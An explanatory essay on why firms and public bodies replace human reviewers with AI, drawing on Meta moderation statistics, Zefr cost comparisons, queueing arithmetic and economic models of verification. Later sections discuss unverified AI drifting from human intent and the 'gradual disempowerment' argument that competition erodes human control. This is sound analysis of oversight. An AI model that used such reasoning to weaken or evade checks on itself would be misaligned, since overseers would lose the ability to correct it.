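# Incentives to replace humans in oversight roles with AI systems

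## What does a human reviewer do, and what counts as replacing one?

Many organisations employ people to check decisions. Content moderators review posts that users have reported, compliance officers review suspicious payments, second readers go over medical scans, and safety drivers sit behind the wheel of self-driving cars. Each performs a human check, a step at which a person can approve, change, stop or later reverse a decision. AI systems can now do much of this checking at lower cost, at any hour and in almost any volume, so firms and public bodies have a reason to replace these people with them. Economists, lawyers and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have examined how far this has gone and when it does harm.

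### A reported post, from first decision to last appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the steps Facebook followed in the first half of 2025 when, for example, a user in France reported a post as bullying. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation.

Software examines the post first. It looks for copies of material that Meta, Facebook's owner, has already found to break its rules, and an AI model estimates how likely the post is to break them. Depending on the result, the software leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it, or puts it in a queue for a person. The user's report does not guarantee that a person will review the post. Meta says that both people and software handle reports, and that when the software can analyse a post, it acts or leaves the post alone without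 human review.

The first person who can stop a post is the reviewer, if the post reaches one. Bullying posts often do, because judging them depends on how the people involved know each other. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as its example of a case that software may not classify with confidence. The reviewer can remove the post, leave it up, or pass it to specialists in the operations and policy teams, who can also stop it. A user who thinks the post is illegal, not just against Facebook's rules, can file a formal notice instead. People review all of these notices except duplicates, and the median time to a first action was 9.2 hours.

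The poster can then ask for another review of a removal, and the person who reported the post can ask for one if it stays up. EU law requires "appropriately qualified staff" at this stage, as Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, points out. The first decision may have involved no human at all. In six months, users complained about 2.25 million removals, and Meta restored 786,034 items. Users also made 1.94 million complaints about posts and other ordinary content left up, and Meta removed 190,252 items as a result.

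A user who loses again can appeal outside the company, to a settlement body such as Appeals Centre Europe or to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear final appeals. At first, the board accepted appeals only from people whose own posts had been removed. Rosen (2021), in *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram*, announced that people could also appeal Facebook's decisions to leave up other users' posts. Users can also go to court.

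Most removals involve none of these people. Software alone made 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary content in the EU in that half-year. But more than half of the automated removals were spam. Without spam, the automated share falls to about two thirds, and for bullying it was only about 15%. These proportions are probably already out of date. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the first deployment of more advanced AI for enforcement, and RTÉ quotes the company's plan to rely less on outside vendors for this work. People will still make "higher-level decisions" such as those on account appeals and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

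### What the reviewer is there for

Lawmakers who require a human in a decision process rarely say what they want that human to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make this criticism in *Humans in the Loop* and list nine possible roles, several of which are unrelated to the accuracy of decisions.

A reviewer's obvious job is to catch errors. A check can fail by letting a bad case through (a miss) or by stopping a good one (a false alarm). *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the examples of a screening programme that overlooks a breast cancer (a miss) and a bank that blocks a legitimate payment (a false alarm). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, since a system set to catch more cancers will also flag more harmless lesions. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. If 50 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent,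 a system that approves every payment is 99.5% accurate but misses all the fraud.

Reviewers also handle cases the system's designers did not foresee. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a treatment's risk assuming that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. They wrote when even the best systems failed on small changes to a task, and that part of their argument has since weakened. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people respond to situations in ways nobody can write down as rules. It is not clear that this excludes machines, because current AI systems learn from examples and do not work from written rules either.

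A reviewer also owes certain things to the person affected by the decision. The reviewer can give reasons, which that person needs in order to accept or contest the decision, and can hear an appeal, including facts that were never in the file. The reviewer can also be answerable for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues think this last role is legitimate only where the human has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

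Reviewers also report when the rules themselves are wrong, and this is the job organisations are most likely to forget. A moderator who keeps removing posts in which people proudly use an old slur about themselves may conclude that the policy needs changing. At Meta, the moderator could report this to policy staff through the company's escalation route. A classifier trained on past decisions under the same policy would keep applying it.

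An accuracy figure measures only part of what a reviewer does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so at most about one removal in ten was a mistake. Precision counts only false alarms. For misses, Meta relies on a separate measure, prevalence, which estimates how much violating material people still see.

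The other figure, in the EU report, is the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. It too leaves out misses, and it counts a false alarm only if Meta reversed it. Meta calls the figure only "directionally approximate". It also depends heavily on which actions it includes. For ordinary content on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so it was above 4.1% in every EU language. This is probably because the 4.1% also covers other actions such as account closures, of which software made 105 million on Facebook alone.

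These numbers don't measure how well a reviewer explains decisions, takes responsibility for them or deals with bad rules. A removal that follows a foolish policy counts as correct. An AI system can therefore be more accurate than human reviewers without doing most of their job. Whether that matters depends on the setting, since most people would want an explanation for a refused benefit but few want one for a deleted spam message.

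### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop approves each decision, while a human on the loop watches the process and steps in on exceptions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by their causal role. The process can't produce a decision without the human in the loop, but it runs by default when the human is on the loop and can only stop or change it. An old scale of automation levels treats "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human objects in time" as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between the human's roles in them.

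On Facebook, the person who reviews a legal notice is "in the loop", while an engineer who watches the automatic removals and can halt them is "on the loop". The staff who handle complaints fit neither label well, because they act after the removal has taken effect.

The distinction matters for incentives because the jobs of people on the loop are easier to cut. The system carries on as before without them, whereas work piles up and somebody notices when the people in the loop are absent.

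A human in the loop may not be paying attention, however. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, often stop to ask the user's permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve.

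### Five degrees of replacement

Replacing a reviewer can mean much less than dismissing one.

1. The organisation abolishes the check. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS flag people for fraud, charge them and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these findings wrong. Where a human reviewer took part the figure was 44%, which is hardly a triumph for human review, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

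2. People see only a sample. Meta audits random samples of decisions by both its software and its reviewers. Sampling is good for measuring errors and poor at repairing them. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 1% of them wrong, and people re-check a random 1%. They will find about 100 errors and get a decent estimate of the error rate, while some 9,900 errors stand. The EDPS adds that the review usually comes after the harm, and that a system which does badly for one small group may escape notice.

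3. AI decides which cases people see. Meta's reviewers once spent most of their time on whatever users reported. Software now ranks the material by how severe it is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's argument is that reviewers used to waste hours on harmless posts, and that seems right. The cost is that a mistake in the ranking can keep a case away from every human who might have noticed the mistake.

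4. A person signs what the AI decided. This is nominal review: a human check that exists on paper but in which the person rarely examines or changes anything. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone proves little, since officers should agree with a good tool. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, would produce the same number. So would pressure at work. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) one participant discusses Avola, a system that makes recommendations to caseworkers. The public register names the caseworker as the final decision-maker. It does not show that the caseworker may be short of time, and may have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation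 in a report that quality-assurance staff will check.

5. New checks have no people in them from the start. Facebook limits how fast an account can post, in order to stop bots, and no moderator ever did that job by hand. Software also made all 893,650 decisions in the EU to stop creators earning money from particular items. People may still have a part at the edges. Meta's reviewers test a new tool's accuracy before it goes live, and creators can complain: they did so 52,535 times, and Meta lifted 19,168 restrictions.

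One organisation can do several of these at once, as Facebook does. Employment figures are a poor guide to how much human checking remains, because only abolition reliably leads to job losses. A firm that moves to nominal review may keep all its reviewers, and a check that never involved people has no jobs to cut.

### Why a missing check is hard to notice

Most automated work leaves a product that somebody can inspect. If a bank automates the printing of statements and the machine fails, customers get no statements. A reviewer prevents losses, which leaves no similar product to inspect. When the bank removes the person who reviewed suspicious payments, payments go through faster and the bank saves the salary in the same quarter. The fraud that this person would have stopped arrives months later, and the bank has no record that separates it from fraud that nobody would have stopped.

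A reviewer's own record understates the work. Baum and Laux discuss the supervisor who watches a system closely and rightly does nothing. The output is the same as it would be with no supervisor, yet the supervisor would have stopped a bad one. A manager who sees only the records can't distinguish this person from a colleague who has stopped paying attention. For the same reason, a useless check can survive for years while a valuable one disappears. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns public agencies about a related problem, where an AI system raises the number of cases handled while the people around it get worse at spotting its mistakes. Only the rise in cases appears in the monthly figures.

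False alarms are easier to detect than misses because the person wrongly flagged knows about them. Since the Digital Services Act took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions within the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A miss is discovered only if someone outside the process recognises it and persists in challenging it. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. In 1,400 of them, it reviewed a platform's decision to leave up a post reported as hate speech, and Euronews (2026) reports that it overturned 70% of those decisions. People tend to pursue the cases they expect to win, so 70% is not the platforms' error rate. Measuring that rate would require re-checking a random sample of the posts left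 up, which means paying for some of the human review that automation was supposed to save.

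## Why does AI cost a firm less than a human reviewer?

AI saves a firm money in four ways: each decision costs less, the AI works at any hour, it answers in seconds, and its capacity can grow or shrink quickly with demand at little extra cost per unit. A firm has to pay human reviewers even when they have too little to do, and decisions are delayed when they have too much. For some firms, idle staff and delays probably cost more than the difference in price per decision, which gets most of the attention.

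### Price per decision

Few firms publish what a review costs them. Some of the best figures come from Zefr, a company that checks videos for advertisers who don't want their ads next to content such as war footage. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on the same 1,500 social media videos, using at most the first minute of each. The human cost is the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate. The AI cost is the supplier's price or, for Llama, the rent of a machine to run it. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both misses and false alarms.

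| Reviewer | Total cost | Cost per video | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $974 | 65 cents | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | $459 | 31 cents | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 28 cents | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 1.8 cents | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $25 | 1.7 cents | 0.88 |

The two cheapest models cost less than a thirtieth as much as the human reviewers. They were also less accurate, although the comparison favours the reviewers because a senior colleague of theirs decided which answers were right. On these scores, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite would get roughly 160 of the 1,500 videos wrong and the reviewers about 40. The firm would save about $8 for every extra error, so using the model would save it money overall only if each extra error cost it less than that.

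The cost gap depends heavily on the model and the material. GPT-4o cost 43% as much as the human reviewers and did slightly worse than its smaller version. The gap can be wider for short texts than for video. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) estimated human cost at 8 cents an item, based on a commercial labelling service's price, and put that at roughly 100 times the cost of a language model.

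In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. Costs fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

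Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so applying their rate to moderation or claims review involves some guesswork. A model that scores well on benchmarks may also fail at real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest on its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

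Further cuts in the price of AI hardly matter for work like Zefr's. Replacing a human reviewer with AI already saved 63 cents a video at 2025 prices, and another 13-fold fall in the price of AI would save less than two cents more. Cheaper AI matters more for harder reviews, which need a more expensive model, and for checks that no firm would have paid a person to do.

### Cover around the clock

A week has 168 hours and a full-time reviewer works about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. It takes about 4.9 if each person is away for seven weeks a year, on leave, sick or in training. Zefr's videos were in 12 languages. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times for each language would take nearly 60 people.

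A firm that staffs reviewers around the clock pays them through many quiet hours. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and can clear 10 cases in that time. On a busy afternoon, each case costs $3. If only two cases an hour arrive at night, each costs $15. If the firm pays for an AI model by use, each case costs the same at any hour, and the firm pays nothing when no cases arrive.

The firm can leave nights and weekends unstaffed, but then a case that arrives at 11 p.m. on Friday waits 58 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. With offices in several time zones, the firm can avoid night shifts, but it still has to staff the hours when few cases arrive.

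### Idle reviewers or a queue

Demand also varies within the working day. Take six reviewers who each clear 10 cases an hour, or 60 between them, while 50 an hour arrive. On average they have time to spare. But cases come at random and some take longer than others, so at times all six are busy. The standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and random review times, is:

mean wait = C / (sμ − λ)

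Here s is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of cases each clears in an hour, λ is the number of cases that arrive in an hour, and C is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a new case arrives. In this example C is 0.59, so the mean wait is 0.59/(60 − 50) hours, or about 3.5 minutes.

The wait for review grows much faster than the workload. At 58 cases an hour, which the team can still handle on average, the wait is about 27 minutes. At 65 an hour the team falls behind, and the backlog grows by 5 cases every hour until the rush ends. After eight hours, 40 cases are waiting. Once arrivals return to normal, the team needs another four hours to clear them.

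Two more reviewers would solve this, because a team of eight can take 65 cases an hour with a mean wait of about two minutes. But in an ordinary hour, with 50 cases, the eight are idle for three eighths of their time, and the firm pays them for all of it. The firm has to choose between idle reviewers and a queue. Overtime and outside contractors help somewhat, but a firm can't hire someone for a single busy hour and expect them to know its rules.

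Cases also wait less when the team is larger. Sixty reviewers who face 500 cases an hour are as busy as six who face 50, but a case waits only about four seconds on average, because all sixty are rarely busy at once. A very large operation therefore has less to gain than a small one from using AI to cut waits. In practice, it gets only part of the benefit of its size, because a moderator who reads Maltese but not Slovenian can't help with the Slovenian queue.

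With AI, the firm can buy 50 reviews in one hour and 65 in the next and pay the same for each. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, attribute this to firms being able to replicate AI labour at almost no marginal cost, while the number of available people limits human labour. Copying a model does cost almost nothing, but running one costs more than they suggest. Every video in Zefr's test used computing power, and twice as many videos would have doubled the bill. The firm's saving comes from not paying for capacity it isn't using.

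### A slow gate in a fast process

A human rating takes seconds to minutes, not counting time in the queue, according to *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*. How much this delay matters depends on how long the other steps take. In the example with six reviewers, a case waits 3.5 minutes and takes 6 minutes to review, so the human check adds 9.5 minutes. If the other steps take three days because clerks have to collect documents, this delay is negligible. If software completes the other steps in four seconds, the human check accounts for more than 99% of the total time.

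Human review is now the only step worth speeding up, even though the reviewer is no slower than before. Making the software twice as fast would save two seconds, while halving the time for the human check would save nearly five minutes. As the automated steps get faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time. The delays also add up when one task needs many approvals. An AI agent that stops 20 times for a 9.5-minute check spends more than three hours waiting.

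The harm from a delay in review varies a great deal. A shopper whose payment hangs for ten minutes may give up, especially if a rival approves payments instantly. A person who has waited three weeks for a decision on a benefit won't mind another ten minutes. Delay can also do harm when no customer is waiting, because people can keep viewing a post that breaks the rules until it is reviewed.

A manager can speed up a process without dismissing any reviewers. The manager can give them less time per case, send them fewer cases, or move them from in the loop to on the loop, so that decisions no longer wait for them.

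### Knowledge that runs on computing power

Elastic supply is also central to the economic model of AI and expertise in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023). The model starts from an economy without AI, where each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1. Problems vary in difficulty over the same range, and a person solves those no harder than z, so z is also the share of problems that person can solve.

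Firms have less knowledgeable workers try problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". Each request for help takes a fraction h of a solver's time, so one solver can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers, where z is the share of problems workers solve themselves. If a request takes half a unit of time and workers solve 80% of problems, one solver can support 10 workers.

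An expert's time limits how many questions they can answer in a day, however many they know the answers to. In the economic model, AI removes this limit because a firm can apply the same knowledge simultaneously on all the computing power it rents. Each unit of computing power does the work of one person with equal knowledge.

The effect on people's work depends on how capable the AI is. An AI at the level of the workers takes over routine problems and pushes people towards the exceptions. A more advanced AI, at the level of the solvers, also takes over exceptions and pushes some solvers back into routine work. Human reviewers often handle exceptions, so the more advanced AI threatens their jobs.

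The model is less useful for estimating the size of the saving. It predicts that the wage of a person who knows exactly as much as the AI will fall until it equals the rent on the computing power. Actual wages do not fall from 65 cents a video to 2 cents, so firms replace people. The main version of the model also assumes there is more work than people and machines could ever do, so it has no unemployment. This assumption fits checking poorly, because the number of posts or payments determines the amount of work. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with more computing power than the available work requires. In that economy, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, which seems closer to what happens in a review department.

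In a later model, from *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), the AI tries every problem first and refers its failures to a person. One person can then back up 1/(failure rate) machines: 20 if the AI fails on 5% of problems, 100 if it fails on 1%. The value of the person's time is the share of referred problems they can solve. Suppose the AI solves 90% of problems alone and 95% with human help, so the person solves half of the referrals. If better AI raises these figures to 96% and 98.5%, people solve only 2.5% of all problems instead of 5%, but they solve five eighths of the referrals. A smaller human team can therefore be worth more per hour.

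The calculation leaves out queues and idle time, as the economists acknowledge. A more serious problem for reviewing is that the AI in the model always finds out when it has failed. An AI reviewer that wrongly approves a payment doesn't detect its mistake, so it never passes the payment to a person.

### What the firm still pays for

A firm that needs a few thousand extra AI reviews in an hour can normally get them. But total supply is limited, so if many other firms want extra capacity in the same hour, the firm may face usage limits or a higher price. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips "continues to outstrip supply", even though the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on the number of AI agents that could soon exist at nearly 2 billion, if they run on cheap models.

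An outage stops every AI reviewer at once, whereas six human reviewers rarely all fall ill on the same day. An AI service that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year, and during those hours the firm must hold every case, let every case through or switch to another supplier. This is a small problem for cases that can wait, because the AI clears the backlog quickly once it is running again. But a bank that has to approve card payments within seconds needs a fallback, which it must pay for all year.

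Set-up costs mostly deter small firms. If a firm spends $50,000 to connect an AI reviewer to its systems and test it, and then saves 63 cents a video, it recovers the $50,000 after about 79,000 videos. A large platform reviews that many quickly, but a firm with 1,500 videos a year would need about 53 years.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) examined when automation saves money across 420 visual work tasks. Good accuracy was fairly cheap to reach, but near-perfect accuracy could cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest arrangement was often to automate part of a task and keep people for the rest. For individual firms, automation was worth its cost for work that accounted for only about 11% of the pay in these tasks. That share rose sharply when one supplier could spread development costs over many customers. Most firms now buy language models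 from such suppliers, so 11% is probably too low an estimate for text review.

Monitoring the AI also requires people. If reviewers re-check 1% of Zefr's videos at 65 cents each, the checks add an average of 0.65 cents per video, more than a third of the AI's own cost. As AI gets cheaper, these checks come to cost more than the AI does.

The cases that the AI can't settle usually cost more than the monitoring. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Zefr, trained a second model to predict when an AI moderator was wrong, and chose the threshold for sending a case to a person that minimised cost. Depending on the AI, people still received 16% to 26% of the texts and 5% to 27% of the videos. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably refer fewer cases. If people review 20% of the videos at 65 cents each, they add 13 cents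 to the AI's 1.8 cents per video. The firm then saves 77% of the cost of human review instead of 97%, and almost nine tenths of its remaining spending is human pay. These figures exclude any extra pay needed to keep reviewers attentive.

That makes the remaining team an obvious target for the next round of savings, and Zefr's own figures show little financial reason to keep it. A review costs the company about 0.64 times as much as an error. Even if the human reviewer is always right, referring cases therefore saves money only when the AI would have been wrong in more than 64% of them. The published scores for text imply a figure of about 70% for GPT-4o-mini and about 60% for GPT-4o, so the human team roughly breaks even. Bachar and colleagues report much larger savings, but their cost formula counts each caught error twice, once by removing the loss and once by subtracting it again. They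 also count only the business Zefr expects to lose when dissatisfied customers leave as the cost of an error, which excludes harm to anyone else.

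## When does a firm gain by removing a human check, and who pays for the errors?

An AI reviewer's mistake can lose a firm customers, but it can also hurt people who pay the firm nothing, such as the target of a threat that stays online. The damage to the firm is its private loss, and the damage to others is external harm. A firm that considers only its private loss will remove some checks that are worth more than they cost once harm to others is counted.

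### The keep-or-remove rule

Let p be the chance that the AI errs on a case and q the chance that the reviewer catches such an error. Let c be the cost of reviewing a case and d the cost of the delay. The reviewer prevents an error in a fraction p × q of all cases, so the firm gains by keeping the check if

p × q × private loss > c + d

and society as a whole gains if

p × q × (private loss + external harm) > c + d

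Suppose the AI errs on 1% of cases, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and review and delay together cost the firm $3 a case. Each uncaught error costs the firm $300 and other people $700. The reviewer prevents six errors in every 1,000 cases, which saves the firm $1.80 a case and other people $4.20, for a total of $6. The firm therefore gains $1.20 a case by dropping the check. If it handles one million cases a year, it gains $1.2 million and other people lose $4.2 million.

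If the AI errs on only 0.1% of cases, the same check is worth 60 cents a case in total to everyone affected. It is then right to drop the check, even though a few people will be harmed by errors that a reviewer would have caught.

| AI error rate | Worth to the firm | Worth to everyone | Cost | Firm's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.18 | $0.60 | $3 | Drop | Drop |
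| 1% | $1.80 | $6 | $3 | Drop | Keep |
| 3% | $5.40 | $18 | $3 | Keep | Keep |

With these costs, the firm keeps the human check if the AI errs on more than 1.67% of cases, while society gains from the check if the AI errs on more than 0.5%. Their interests conflict only between those two rates. This range widens as external harm grows relative to the firm's own loss, and disappears if there is no external harm. Zefr's 64% threshold comes from the same rule.

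Reviewers also stop some correct decisions. If a reviewer stops a share f of the AI's correct decisions, at a cost of g each, the full cost of the check is c + d + (1 − p) × f × g. In the 1% example, with f at 2% and g at $50, these false alarms add 99 cents, and the check is still worth keeping. With g at $200, they add $3.96, which brings the total to $6.96, more than the check is worth to anyone.

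A firm can also have an incentive to keep a check when its false alarms mostly hurt other people. When a bank blocks a legitimate payment, much of the harm falls on the customer, who may miss a rent deadline. If the bank loses far more money from fraud than from blocked payments, it may keep a check that does more harm than good.

The firm also has to know p, but missed errors tend to surface late or never. Suppose the AI errs on 3% of cases but the firm records only a third of the errors. The firm values the check at $1.80 a case and drops it. The check was worth $5.40, so dropping it loses the firm $2.40 a case. The rule also leaves out the reviewer's other work, such as giving reasons and hearing appeals, because nobody has a good price for it.

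### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of a whole economy on a similar comparison. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks.) Every task has two costs. The cost to automate it is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify the result is

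wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ reviewer's experience

The time it takes to learn the outcome matters because a reviewer who approves something remains responsible until then. Software can report a coding error within milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail.

In the model, firms automate a task when that costs less than a person's wage. They can afford a human check when it costs less than the "verification budget", the most they will pay for safety on that task. The two conditions divide all work into four zones:

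| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

People still do the work in the bottom row. AI does the work in both the Safe Industrial Zone and the Runaway Risk Zone. People check that work in the Safe Industrial Zone, but nobody can afford to check it in the Runaway Risk Zone.

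The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. If these shares are 40% and 50%, the gap is minus 10 percentage points. Doubling computing power doubles the automatable share to 80%, and the gap becomes plus 30 points. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to keep widening.

The gap is an imperfect measure of the danger. Suppose that, before the doubling, only 30% of tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify. In that case, AI does another 10% of tasks without a check, even though the gap is negative. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this can happen, but their equation for how far AI drifts from what people intend uses only the gap, so it gives zero drift here.

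Unverified use of AI is "privately rational" in the Runaway Risk Zone for the same reason that a firm removes a check under the keep-or-remove rule. The firm expects to lose less from failures than it would pay for checks, so it takes the savings and leaves the remaining harm to others. The verification budget corresponds to p × q × private loss, and the cost to verify corresponds to c + d.

In an extension of the model, the firm sets its own verification budget to minimise the total of what it spends on verification and what it must pay for harm done by unverified AI. The budget rises with the amount the firm must pay for a given harm and with the number of AI agents it runs, and falls as the AI becomes better behaved. If harm costs the firm nothing, it spends as little on verification as it can. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to keep hiring expert reviewers in fields such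 as healthcare, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm, and to do without them where the harm is spread thinly over many people.

How much of this do they derive, and how much do they assume? They prove four propositions:

- With enough computing power, every task becomes cheap to automate, while human experience limits what people can verify.
- When people do less routine work, they gain less experience, and verification becomes more expensive.
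- Without human oversight, an AI system drifts steadily away from what people intend as long as the gap is positive.
- A larger budget, more training or faster feedback extends what people can verify.

These results follow from the equations, but much of the conclusion is built into those equations. Computing power lowers the cost to automate and does not appear in the cost to verify, so more of it cannot narrow the gap. Catalini and colleagues consider AI that checks other AI, but assume that the two share blind spots. The core model also assumes that firms deploy AI, even unchecked, wherever it is cheaper than a worker. It takes the wage, the growth of computing power and the budget as given. The budget becomes a choice only in the extension, which they sketch and leave for fuller treatment later. They do not fit the core model to data, so it gives no estimate of the size of the Runaway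 Risk Zone.

Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful. The first is that the cost of a check depends on how long the outcome takes to appear. A loan officer may spend 20 minutes on a loan whose outcome takes five years to appear, and the formula counts all five years as a cost. By that measure, banks could hardly afford to review loans, yet they have long employed people to do so. The second is a fixed wage, which makes experienced reviewers cheaper per check. When Catalini and colleagues let pay rise faster than skill, experienced reviewers become more expensive per check, and the benefit of training can reverse. The model is more useful for identifying what matters, mainly the firm's liability and how soon errors come to light, than for predicting outcomes.

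### The competition argument

A firm can gain from removing a human check whether or not it has rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition forces firms to remove such checks, and that people could lose control of the economy this way without any AI trying to seize it.

One argument for replacing people starts from the claim that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than they do about such things as investments and supply chains. That seems likely, but a firm can gain by removing a human check even when the AI is less accurate. Zefr's cheapest AI reviewers were less accurate than its human reviewers and could still save money.

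The next premise is that firms with strict human oversight will be at a "significant competitive disadvantage". This is true only if the check costs the firm more than it saves. Suppose two firms sell the same service, with other costs of $20 a case and the same 1% error rate as before. The firm with a reviewer pays $3 a case for the check and loses $1.20 to the errors the reviewer misses, for a total of $24.20. The firm without one loses $3 to errors, for a total of $23, so it can charge about 5% less. Customers who compare only prices will choose the service without the check, even though it costs society $30 a case once external harm is included, compared with $27 for the service with the check.

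At an error rate of 3%, the same calculation favours the careful firm, at $26.60 against $29. Competition therefore helps firms keep a check that saves them more than it costs, but puts them at a disadvantage if the check mainly protects other people. A manager who wants to keep such a check out of conscience may not be able to for long. The pressure to drop it depends on the price of the product. A difference of $1.20 matters a good deal on a $23 service and hardly at all on a $5,000 loan.

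The pressure to drop the check is stronger than these totals suggest, because a firm that does so can undercut more careful rivals until its losses appear. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini told Murray that skipping verification builds up hidden risk, much as quick fixes in software leave engineers with work to do later.

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that investors will prefer firms that can grow by copying AI over firms that have to train people. Expecting this, firms and workers invest less in human skills, which makes AI still more attractive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a similar argument and add that the process may be hard to reverse, because people lose the skills to take back control and essential services come to depend on AI. A single firm would then pay more to restore a check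 than it would have paid to keep it. The effect is plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues assert it without measuring it.

The argument also assumes that government will not stop the process. Employers pay payroll taxes on human workers and must follow rules on wages and safety, while AI systems, according to Kulveit and colleagues, operate in a "regulatory vacuum". That was too strong even in January 2025, when the Digital Services Act already required qualified staff to take part in handling users' complaints. They argue more convincingly that firms that profit from AI can use the money to influence the rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, replies that people will still have the vote. They could ban AI from critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only as they build up a record of trustworthiness. The disagreement is about whether voters would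 act before the firms' influence became too great, and neither paper can settle that.

Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to humanity as a whole. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, so institutions that no longer need that work may stop serving people. This broader claim depends on AI replacing most human labour and on failures in the economy, culture and government reinforcing one another. The removal of reviewers is weak evidence for it, because a firm can dismiss all its reviewers in a country where people still earn, spend and vote.

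### Ways to make the firm bear the harm

If the firm had to bear more of the harm, keeping the check would no longer put it at a competitive disadvantage. In the 1% example, the firm keeps the reviewer once an error costs it $500, because 0.006 × $500 = $3. It already loses $300 per error, so bearing another $200, less than a third of the external harm, would be enough.

Concern for its reputation may give a firm some reason to keep a human check. A serious public mistake can lose the firm far more in business than it saved on the reviewer. But this happens only if people learn of the error and connect it to the firm, which is more likely for a wrongly closed account than for a fraud that nobody traced. At Zefr, the expected loss of customers is only about enough to justify the cost of the human reviewers.

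Liability is more direct, because a court can make the firm pay people who were never its customers. Suppose the law entitles victims to the full $700, but only one in five finds out what happened and wins a claim. The firm then expects to pay another $140 per error, which raises the value of the check to $2.64. It still drops the check and pays the claims that succeed. If one victim in three wins, the check is worth $3.20 and the firm keeps the reviewer.

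*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine whether the developers or the operators of an AI system should be liable for its false output. It reaches a related result, that making the operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. In the example, liability at the one-in-five rate compensates some victims but prevents no errors.

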